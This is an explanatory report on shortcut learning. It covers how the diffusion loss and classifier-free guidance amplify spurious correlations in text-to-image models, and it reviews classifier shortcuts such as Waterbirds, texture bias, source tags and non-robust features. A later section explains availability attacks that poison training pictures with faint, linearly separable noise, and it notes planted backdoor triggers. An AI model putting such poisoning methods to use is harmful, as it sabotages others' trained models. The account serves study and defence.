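# Shortcut learning in text-to-image diffusion models

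## What a shortcut is, and how a diffusion model learns from captions

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a trained model relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data. Researchers first documented it in image classifiers, which are networks that assign labels to pictures. If most of the cows in a classifier's training pictures stand on grass, it may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt, but it also learns from examples, usually a very large number of captioned pictures from the web. Many of the best-known text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. If most of the training pictures captioned "duck" show a pond, such a model may learn to associate the word "duck" with water.

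It is less clear here than in the cow example whether the model has made a mistake. To tell when it has, we need a definition of a shortcut and some idea of what a diffusion model is trained to optimise.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network could learn by which pictures they work on. Some rules work only on the training pictures, while others also work on new pictures from the same source. A shortcut is a rule of the second kind that fails on pictures that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule would still succeed. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on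 new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Both rules fit the training data, so nothing in that data indicated which one was intended.

Steinmann and colleagues formalized this definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). A task maps input features to target features, and only some of the input features are relevant to solving it as intended. Any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the target is spurious, even if it is perfect, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its output on such a correlation. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the task. In their running example, sorting water birds from land birds, the correlation with a water background is spurious only because the task is to judge the bird. They also distinguish world-induced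 correlations, which hold in reality, from sampling-induced correlations, which come from how the data were collected. The water background is world-induced, since water birds do spend time on water. A photographer's signature that appears on all the water bird pictures and no others would be sampling-induced.

For both classifiers and generators, a spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between two things, neither of which is part of what the other means. Ducks and water are an example, since a duck on a lawn is still a duck. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious correlation, so it works on data like the training data and fails when the correlation no longer holds. In a text-to-image model, the inputs are words and the targets are the contents of the picture. Words such as "pond", "lake" and "swimming" are relevant to drawing water, but "duck" is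 not, so "draw water whenever the prompt contains 'duck'" is a shortcut.

### From a caption to a picture

Training begins by spoiling pictures. The training program takes a clean picture x₀ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so at low t the picture is slightly grainy and at the highest t only noise remains. (Many models apply this to a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels.) A network called the denoiser receives the noisy picture x_t, the step t and the caption c, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts its weights to make the average squared error small:

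E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction, and E is the average over captioned pictures, steps and draws of noise. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) describes this loss with class labels such as "malamute" as the condition; a text-to-image model uses captions instead. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly runs the denoiser and removes part of the noise it predicts.

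A text encoder converts the caption into numbers the denoiser can use. It splits the caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector that also reflects other words in the caption. Many diffusion models use CLIP's text encoder, which was trained alongside an image encoder to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Like the diffusion model, CLIP learned from captioned images, so it may bring its own associations between words and visual features.

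Cross-attention layers inside the denoiser pass these vectors to the picture. Each region of the picture produces a query vector, and each token produces a key vector and a value vector. The closer a region's query is to a token's key, the more weight the token gets in that region. The weights for each region add up to 1, and the region receives the weighted average of the values. Laid out over the picture, the weights form an attention map, which shows how strongly each word influences each region. The token "duck" can influence the background as well as the part of the picture that holds the duck, and if that helps to predict the noise in the background, training will strengthen the connection.

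### What the loss rewards

The best possible prediction under squared error is the average of the right answers given the predictor's inputs. For the denoiser, this is E[ε | x_t, t, c], the mean of all the noise that could have produced this noisy picture under this caption. The loss is therefore the sum of an irreducible error, which no denoiser can avoid, and the squared distance between the denoiser's prediction and that mean. Ho and Salimans point out that if the model is correct and the number of steps grows without limit, its samples follow the distribution of the training data. When the model is conditioned on a caption, this is the distribution of pictures given that caption.

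If 95% of the training pictures captioned "duck" show water, a model that fits the data perfectly will draw water for the prompt "duck" 95% of the time. Somebody who cared only about the meaning of the word might prefer a model that drew water half the time, but that model would have a higher loss. The loss contains no term for whether water belongs to the concept of a duck. It penalises departures from the data, so it penalises removing the spurious correlation with water just as it penalises removing the beak.

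A classifier, by contrast, goes from image to label. If it relies on water, it gets the other 5% of the ducks wrong, so at least those training pictures count against the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues add that a classifier can pick any one feature that separates the classes and ignore the rest of the object. A generator has to draw the whole scene from text, so "duck" must still produce a duck, and the shortcut is in what the model draws with it. This also makes the shortcut easier to find, because the water is visible in the picture, whereas a classifier's shortcut stays hidden behind correct labels until somebody tests the network on unusual pictures.

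Real networks do not fit their training data perfectly, and their errors may strengthen a spurious correlation. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains class-conditional diffusion models on data with strong spurious correlations, and claims that the models learn the biased distribution and amplify it. Any such amplification may come partly from the sampling method that nearly all image generators use.

### Guidance

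Sampled in the plain way, diffusion models tend to give incoherent pictures that follow the prompt poorly. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced. During training the program now and then replaces the caption with an empty one, written ∅, so the same denoiser also learns to predict noise without a caption. During sampling it makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

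ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + w · (ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅))

At w = 1, this is the plain captioned prediction, without guidance. (Ho and Salimans count from zero, so their w is one lower.) Guidance improves quality greatly. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) cites an ImageNet model whose FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, falls from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at a scale of 1.5.

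The price is diversity. As *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) explains, guidance replaces the distribution p(x|c) of pictures given the caption with a tilted one. In a form equivalent to the one given there, the density is proportional to

p(x) · (p(x|c) / p(x))^w

where p(x) is the distribution of all pictures, whatever their captions. Suppose that water appears in 20% of all pictures and in 95% of those captioned "duck". Pictures with water then get the weight 0.2 × (0.95/0.2)^w and pictures without it 0.8 × (0.05/0.8)^w.

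| w | Weight, water | Weight, no water | Share with water | Ducks without water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 1.5 | 2.07 | 0.0125 | 99.4% | about 1 in 167 |
| 2 | 4.51 | 0.0031 | 99.9% | about 1 in 1,445 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 0.0002 | 99.999% | about 1 in 110,000 |

Each increase of 1 in w multiplies the odds of water by 76, because the odds are 19 to 1 among duck pictures and 1 to 4 among all pictures. Guidance strengthens whatever shift the caption causes from an attribute's overall share. If 60% of duck pictures but 80% of all pictures showed daylight, guidance at w = 2 would cut daylight from 60% to 36%. Guidance can also help the user. If a model draws a lawn in 60% of its pictures for "a duck on a lawn", and lawns make up 10% of all pictures, w = 2 raises the share to about 95%.

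These figures come from a formula that real samplers only approximate. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proved that neither of two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, produces the tilted distribution in general. In a one-dimensional example with an exact solution, the formula gives a variance of 0.25 at w = 7. Both samplers narrow the distribution further, to about 0.15 for DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and about 0.016 for DDIM, which adds none.

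The duck arithmetic's second weakness is that it treats a picture as a single fact, water or no water. In a finished picture where the bird is clearly visible, the caption "duck" fits equally well on a pond and on a lawn. The ratio p(x|c)/p(x) is then about the same for both, so the formula would barely change the 95%. But guidance acts at every step, including the early ones, when noise hides the bird and little more than a broad patch of blue shows through. The blue is then evidence for "duck", so strengthening the caption's influence also strengthens the blue. Bradley and Nakkiran make the general point with two clusters of data that are far apart. The tilt hardly changes the clusters when they are clean, but it does change them when there is enough noise to merge them. So the 99.9% shows the direction of the effect but is not a forecast for any particular model.

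Measurements support the predicted direction. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) trains a diffusion model on coloured digits, whose share of red ranges from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, and varies the guidance. The share of red without guidance explained almost all the variation in how much guidance amplified a digit's colour (R² = 0.95), and a similar relationship held for text-to-image models (R² between 0.88 and 0.96). The formula implies that guidance should not change a digit's share of red if it equals the overall share, which was 50%. The fitted curve put that point at 45%.

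The formula also implies that the rarer alternative almost vanishes as w grows, which seems to overstate the effect. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, took prompts for which FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, split almost evenly between two outcomes without guidance, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They used 512 starting noises per prompt. As they raised the guidance, the share of one outcome grew. Their theory predicts which one: roughly the picture that the model makes when the starting noise contributes no layout. Guidance can therefore turn a near tie into a preference, but in these tests some pictures still showed the other outcome even at high settings.

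### Defaults and override failures

If a user types "a duck" and the model draws a duck on a pond, the pond is a reasonable choice because the prompt doesn't specify the surroundings. A model's default is what it draws for an attribute that the prompt leaves unstated. If the user types "a duck on a dry lawn" and the model still draws a pond, this is an override failure, in which the model draws its default instead of the attribute stated in the prompt.

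Only the override failure is plainly an error, because the picture contradicts the prompt. Calling a default wrong requires a standard from outside the prompt, and the possible standards conflict. The share of ducks shown on ponds could be expected to match the training pictures, match real ducks, or be an even split. The choice matters little for ducks, but people do care about the gender of a doctor, and they disagree about which standard should apply. Even a default of 99.9%, far from the share in the training data, is a fault only for somebody who wants the model to match the data.

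An override failure is also better evidence of a shortcut than a default is. A model that had learned the data perfectly, including the rare dry ducks, would draw water 95% of the time for "a duck" and never for "a duck on a dry lawn". A model that had learned the rule "duck, therefore water" would produce similar pictures for the short prompt but fail on the long one. The default alone therefore cannot distinguish the two models, just as pictures with the usual layout could not show what the star-and-moon network had learned. An override failure still needs a control, because a model that also cannot draw a dry lawn under a dog has a general problem with dry lawns.

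The two can arise from the same association. Steinmann and colleagues list generative models among the field's open problems and mention text-to-image models that associate poverty with dark skin "even when queried otherwise".

### Three routes from the data to the picture

This report groups the failures by three causes in the training data. The grouping is provisional, not an established taxonomy, and a single case can have more than one cause.

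In one route, the model uses patterns in its training data to fill in an attribute the prompt doesn't state. No prompt specifies everything, so the denoiser must choose the weather, the background, a person's age and other details, and training with this loss leads it to choose them in the proportions found in the training set. Guidance then amplifies whatever the caption made more common than usual. The result is a default, and the correlations behind it are often world-induced.

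A model can also fall back on a shortcut when a user asks for a combination that is rare or absent in the training data. The loss weights each combination by how often it occurs. One that makes up a millionth of the training set supplies about a millionth of the terms in the average, and one that never occurs supplies none, so two models that differ only on an absent combination have the same loss. What they draw depends on how they extrapolate, and override failures arise when they apply the rule that worked for nearly every duck in the training set. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, describe the problem as a mismatch between training, which averages over conditions as they occur together in the data, and use, where a user wants to set each condition independently. They tested rare combinations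 on two synthetic datasets of points, not images, and measured the distance between generated and true samples. Guidance roughly doubled the median distance on one dataset, from 0.73 to 1.56, and reduced it on the other, from 4.79 to 4.08, so more guidance does not seem to be a reliable fix for rare requests.

The remaining route ties a phrase to an irrelevant mark or a pattern of noise, such as a stock agency's watermark. These correlations are sampling-induced, and they can be very easy to learn. If every picture with a certain phrase in its caption has the same mark in the same corner, the denoiser can predict that corner almost exactly from the phrase alone. The mark can be invisible to a person, since the denoiser's only task is to predict patterns of pixels. It can also be deliberate. Steinmann and colleagues treat planted triggers, which an attacker ties to a chosen output by adding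 doctored examples to the training data, as spurious correlations of the same kind. Under a strict reading of the definition, a stray watermark is only a default, because the prompt did not mention watermarks. It is still easy to condemn, since hardly any user who leaves watermarks unmentioned wants one.

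## Shortcuts in image classifiers: backgrounds, textures, source tags and invisible noise

An image classifier can give correct labels while relying on an irrelevant feature. To expose such shortcuts, researchers found or made pictures in which the feature did not have its usual relationship to the label. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2022, and it produced the standard examples of shortcut learning and the usual ways of measuring it.

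### Animals in unfamiliar places

Papers on shortcuts often cite *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) for its example of a classifier missing a cow on a beach. The example is an illustration based on three photographs given to a commercial tagging service. The top tag for cows on a pasture was "cow". For a cow on a beach, the top five tags included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

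Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from camera traps at 20 locations in the American Southwest. Camera traps stay in one place and take pictures when heat or movement triggers them, so the background hardly changes within a location and no photographer chooses the scene. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the locations and tested it on pictures taken at those ten on other days and at nine new locations. The network misclassified 20.83% of the pictures from the familiar locations and 41.08% of those from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

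The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the background from other differences between locations. A new location also brings a different camera, lighting and angle of view, any of which could have contributed to the errors. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the scene, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, still more than twice as high.

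### Waterbirds and the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, isolated the background by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared on both backgrounds equally often. The dataset, called Waterbirds, became a standard test.

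*ExMap* (2024) lists the sizes of the four groups formed by pairing two kinds of bird with two backgrounds. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those sizes.

| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures | Weight in average accuracy | Loss to the average if 40% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 73.0% | 29.2 points |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 3.8% | 1.5 points |
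| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 1.2% | 0.5 points |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 22.0% | 8.8 points |

Sagawa and colleagues weighted average accuracy by each group's share of the training set, so it estimates accuracy on new pictures with the same mix of groups. After standard training, a ResNet-50, a common image network, had an average accuracy of 97.3%. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest among the four groups, was 60.0%.

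Both figures can be true because of how the average is weighted. Getting 40% of either large group wrong would have lowered the average by at least 8.8 points, but the network lost only 2.7, so the group with 60.0% accuracy must be one of the two small groups, in which bird and background disagree. If it was the waterbirds on land, those errors lowered the average by only about half a point. A rule that looked only at the background would get every picture in both small groups wrong and still average 95.0%, so an average of 97.3% is weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise birds.

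The network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which break the background pattern. It had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked for new ones. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes this as a particular risk for models with more adjustable weights than they need, because they can memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut for everything else. The network's accuracy early in training is consistent with this explanation. After one pass through the data, its average accuracy was already 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background rule would give.

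Sagawa and colleagues also tested a remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Standard training reduces the average loss, whereas group DRO reduces the loss of the worst-performing group. It needs a group label for every training picture, so someone must already know the spurious feature. It also has little effect once the network fits every training picture, because no group has any loss left to reduce. They therefore combined it with measures that prevent a perfect fit, such as a strong penalty on large weights. In their tuned comparison, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% with standard training to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

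The pattern seen with artificially pasted birds also appeared in real photographs. In a set of 162,770 celebrity portraits, only 1,387 showed blond men. A network trained to tell blond hair from dark reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

### Texture against shape

Besides backgrounds, a classifier can rely on one aspect of the object itself and neglect the rest. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture pointed to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so a wrong answer could not arise because a network failed to recognise the original shape or texture. They then showed the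 mixed pictures to the networks and to people, who had to pick one of 16 categories.

Some pictures were hard for everyone, and the researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. In those answers, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

To test whether this preference came from the network's design or its training data, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Shapes mostly survived, but textures no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time in the same test, so the design did not prevent a network from learning shape. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet had little need to learn it. A modified network that could see only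 patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When the researchers trained and tested this network on repainted pictures, the figure was 10.0%.

Texture fits the definition of a shortcut less well than background does, because wrinkled grey skin is arguably part of what an elephant is. It was reasonable for the networks to use texture, but they relied on it far more than people do, and this led to errors when texture conflicted with shape. All four networks were trained to output labels. Researchers have used diffusion models as classifiers to test whether generative training produces the same preference.

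### The horse classifier that read a source tag

In the bird and texture experiments, the researchers chose the suspicious feature in advance. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a shortcut that nobody had suspected. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces.) The team compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They tested a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the picture and applies a linear rule to the summary.

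The deep network had a higher mean score than the Fisher vector classifier, 72.12 against 59.99, but on horses the two were nearly equal, at 81.60 and 80.45. The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output score among the pixels. For the deep network, most of the score fell on the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, most of it fell on the lower left corner of some pictures, where a small line of text named the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the benchmark's pictures were collected automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark.

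A heat map only suggests what a classifier relies on, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse. The benchmark's test score could not reveal this reliance on the tag, because the test pictures came from the same source and had the same tags.

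The deep network also learned a shortcut. The training program made each picture square by repeating the pixels along its border, which usually added a strip of plain blue sky to pictures of aeroplanes. The network used this strip as evidence for "aeroplane", and its output changed considerably when the researchers padded the pictures differently. They had missed the shortcut when they inspected heat maps by eye, and found it only after a program grouped the heat maps by similarity.

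Modern ImageNet classifiers take similar shortcuts. The Spurious ImageNet dataset has 75 pictures for each of 100 classes, chosen because they lack the object but contain something that classifiers associate with it. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-wise Spurious Feature Generation* (MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of four classifiers on the hummingbird pictures, none of which contains a hummingbird. The classifiers labelled between 33% and 93% of them "hummingbird", depending on the classifier. In one picture of a red flower, changing the flower's colour changed the label. The pictures were selected to cause mistakes, so these rates don't indicate how often the mistake happens in ordinary use. The variation between classifiers shows that a shortcut found in one network may be much weaker in another trained on the same classes.

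### Features that people cannot see

Classifiers also appear to rely on features that people cannot see, unlike a lake, a texture or a line of text. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, pictures with a tiny, computed change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer although a person sees no difference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the change alters real patterns in the picture that help predict the label but are imperceptible to people. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as malfunctions.

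Their definitions make this precise for a task with two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

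E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It predicts the label well on ordinary pictures, but a small change to the picture can reverse the prediction. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour the features that people recognise.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real data by building a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each picture, they chose another class and computed a small change that made an existing classifier assign the picture to that class. They then saved the changed picture with the new label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, but still look like a dog to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures, and it classified ordinary, unaltered pictures with good accuracy when measured against their correct labels.

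In one version of the experiment, they chose the new class at random, so a picture's visible contents carried almost no information about its new label. The network must have learned from the added changes, and what it learned also worked on real cats. In another version, they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat. The visible contents then predicted the label perfectly in the training set but were misleading in the test, since a network that had learned to label anything that looked like a dog as a cat would get every real dog wrong. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that this result shows networks can learn non-robust features even when visible features with a conflicting meaning are also available.

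The main objection is that useful non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use these features, and from which a new network cannot learn anything that carries over to real pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed to explain every adversarial example, and that useful non-robust features are enough to make standard networks vulnerable. The objection rules out the broad reading of their title, that all adversarial examples are features, but does not undermine the relabelling result, which is the part that matters for shortcuts.

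Whether a non-robust feature counts as a shortcut depends on the test data. Unlike a memorised training picture, it works on new pictures from the same source, but it fails on pictures altered to reverse it, which matches the definition of a shortcut. A pattern that nobody can perceive also seems unlikely to be part of what people mean by "cat".

### Noise that makes training data useless

If networks readily learn invisible patterns, somebody could plant one on purpose. An availability attack adds faint noise to training pictures so that a network trained on them fails on clean ones. One motive is privacy, since people who post photographs may not want a company to train face recognition on them. By 2022, several such attacks computed their noise in quite different ways. Some searched for noise that maximised the trained network's errors on clean pictures. Another minimised the training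 loss, on the theory that a network with no loss has nothing left to learn. Others reused ordinary adversarial examples.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that these attacks all used noise that was almost linearly separable by class. They separated the noise from the pictures, gave each piece of noise its picture's label, and trained a linear classifier, which can only compare weighted sums of pixel values. On the pictures of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, a linear classifier fitted 49.9% of the labels. On the noise, it fitted 100% for most of the attacks and 91.5% for the hardest. The noise was therefore far easier to learn than the objects in the pictures.

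This might have been a side effect of the attacks rather than the reason they worked. Yu and colleagues therefore made noise that had this property and no other connection to the pictures. For each class, they picked a different corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew random points around it. They turned each point into an image by expanding every coordinate into a uniform patch of 8 × 8 pixels. They then made this image too faint for a person to see and added it to a training picture of the matching class.

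A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures classified 94.69% of the clean test pictures correctly. When trained on pictures with the synthetic noise, it classified 13.54% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Of the six published attacks in the comparison, only the one based on adversarial examples lowered accuracy further, to 6.25%. The synthetic noise took seconds to generate and required no knowledge of the pictures, while the leading attacks took about an hour for CIFAR-10.

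Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for an attack to succeed, but in one of their own tests it was not. When they gave every pixel its own random value instead of using patches, the noise no longer worked on networks trained with the usual random cropping and flipping, and test accuracy stayed high. The pattern has to be simple and also survive the changes made to the images during training.

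The effect also depends on how many pictures have the noise. With noise on a single class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.7%. With noise on a random 80% of all pictures, the network reached 86.3%, almost the same as a network trained only on the clean 20% (86.5%). It learned almost nothing about the objects from the noisy pictures, but it could still learn from the clean ones. Waterbirds also had training pictures that broke the link between bird and background, but they were only 5% of the total and the network could memorise them. People now add protective perturbations to their photographs in a similar way, to disrupt the personalisation of text-to-image models on them.

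### Classifier robustness in 2025 and 2026

All of these findings relied on labels that gave the correct answer for every picture. The researchers also had to identify a feature that should not affect that answer. They chose some of these features in advance, such as the backgrounds, and discovered others, such as the source tags. Finally, they needed test pictures in which the feature was no longer correlated with the label. Where none existed, they made them by pasting birds onto different backgrounds, repainting textures, editing out tags or removing the noise.

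Progress on Waterbirds has nearly levelled off. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) cut the bird out of each training picture and used a FLUX model to paint four new backgrounds around it. They trained a network to represent each bird the same way on every background, then applied group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for standard training, but older methods in the same comparison reached 92.3% and 92.4%, differences that are within the variation between training runs. The gain was clearer on MetaShift, another benchmark of objects in changing contexts, where the new method reached 81.7% and the best older one 78.3%.

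The method that reached 92.3% retrains only the last layer of an ordinary network, using a balanced set of pictures. Its success suggests that standard training teaches the network to represent the bird, and that much of the shortcut lies in how the last layer weighs the bird against the background. These results all come from a ResNet-50, an architecture from 2015, so they are better evidence about the methods than about the newest vision models.

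The methods also need at least a few examples that break the link. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) removed one of the four combinations of bird and background from training and tested on it. Standard training got 54.8% of those pictures right and group DRO 47.9%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the best of the 13 methods reached 68.6%. Group DRO gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, which it cannot do for a group with no training pictures. New locations also remain a research problem. *WildIng* (2026) uses the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, together with pictures from the African savanna, to test whether a model trained in one region works in another.

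## Coloured digits and smiling faces: correlations planted in the training data

Correlations in a training set of web pictures are hard to identify and measure. Researchers can instead build a small training set with a correlation they choose, train a model on it, and test whether it can generate combinations that break the correlation. Most of these models take a list of attributes, such as "digit 4, colour green", instead of a written caption, but they are trained with the same noise-prediction loss as a text-to-image model.

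Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) made three versions of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten colours, for *CoInD*. In the even version, all 100 combinations of digit and colour were equally common. In the uneven version, each digit had two favoured colours that made up 25% of its pictures each, while the other eight colours made up 6.25% each. In the partial version, the digits 0 to 8 appeared only in their two favoured colours and the 9 in only one, so the training data contained only 19 of the 100 combinations.

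A classifier then checked whether each generated picture had the requested digit and colour. Models trained on the even or the uneven version produced both correctly in 99.98% of pictures, so the uneven correlation caused almost no override failures when the request named both attributes. The model trained on the partial version produced both correctly in only 33.14% of its pictures of unseen combinations.

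### The independence condition

A model can draw a green 4 on request without having learned that digit and colour are separate matters. Gaudi and colleagues tested for this with a condition on the digit c₁, the colour c₂ and the picture x:

p(c₁, c₂ | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x)

In words, once you have seen the picture, being told its colour gives you no further information about its digit. By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to saying that p(x | c₁, c₂) is proportional to p(x | c₁) · p(x | c₂) / p(x). Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x turns the product into a sum:

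∇ log p(x | c₁, c₂) = ∇ log p(x | c₁) + ∇ log p(x | c₂) − ∇ log p(x)

Each gradient, called a score, points in the direction in which the picture becomes more probable. The denoiser provides it, because the score at any given step is the predicted noise multiplied by a negative constant. If the condition holds, a program can draw a green 4 without requesting the two attributes together. It adds the prediction for "4" to the prediction for "green" and subtracts the prediction for an empty request. The model can make all three predictions because the training program blanks out attributes at random, as it does with captions for guidance.

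| Training set | Correct, both attributes in one request | Correct, predictions added | Violation of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 99.98% | 98.15% | 0.16 |
| Uneven | 99.98% | 86.10% | 0.30 |
| Partial (unseen combinations) | 33.14% | 7.40% | 2.75 |

To measure the violation, Gaudi and colleagues used the diffusion model as a classifier. They added noise to a real picture and had the denoiser predict that noise under every possible digit, colour and pair. The smaller the error, the more probable the model considers that description, with p(c | x) proportional to exp(−average squared error). This gives a table P of probabilities for the 100 pairs, and a table Q made by multiplying the digit probabilities by the colour probabilities. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two:

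½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and, in its standard form, cannot exceed 1. But the paper reports values up to 2.75, so the figures are useful for comparing models but not as absolute amounts.

### Why training violates the condition

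In the uneven training set, the correlation itself is enough to explain the violation. When a request names only the digit, the loss rewards the model for matching all the training pictures of that digit, in whatever colours they came:

p_train(x | c₁) = Σ p(x | c₁, c₂) · p_train(c₂ | c₁), summed over the colours c₂

If digit and colour were independent, the last factor would be 10% for every colour, but it is 25% for the digit's usual colours. The prediction for "4" therefore favours the usual colours of a 4, and the prediction for "green" favours the digits that are usually green. Adding the two predictions biases sampling against any unusual pairing. Better training would not remove this bias, because both predictions are correct for the data. As with the duck's blue background under guidance, the damage probably happens early in sampling, while noise still hides the digit and the colour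 serves as evidence of which digit it is.

This argument does not cover the even training set, in which every digit appeared in every colour equally often. Gaudi and colleagues measured the violation there but did not prove it, and it lowered accuracy by less than two points. One possible reason for the violation is that the loss scores each prediction separately and does not measure whether they add up. Noise can also link independent attributes. If a faint smudge could be either a thin digit in a bright colour or a thick digit in a dull one, learning the colour changes the odds of each digit. Even a perfect model would show this dependence, so some of the 0.16 may not be error.

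The correlation also affected the model's default colours. Gaudi and colleagues asked for a 4 without naming a colour and measured the variety of colours by their entropy, which is 3.32 bits if all ten are equally common. The model trained on the uneven set scored 1.71 bits. The training pictures of the 4 work out at 3.0 bits, so the model's output was much less varied in colour than the pictures it was trained on.

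### Adding the condition to the loss

Gaudi and colleagues' remedy, also called CoInD, adds a penalty for violating the condition. The penalty is a Fisher divergence, the average squared distance between the scores of two distributions, which is zero only if the distributions are the same. In terms of the denoiser's predictions, with ∅ for the empty request, it is:

L_CI = E‖ε_θ(c₁, c₂) − ε_θ(c₁) − ε_θ(c₂) + ε_θ(∅)‖²

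Training then minimises the usual loss plus λ · L_CI. If there are more than two attributes, each step uses a random pair. The choice of λ matters because a denoiser whose predictions did not depend on the requested attributes at all would make four identical predictions and bring the penalty to zero. Accuracy rose with λ at first, but at large values the model's output began to lose its dependence on the requested attributes.

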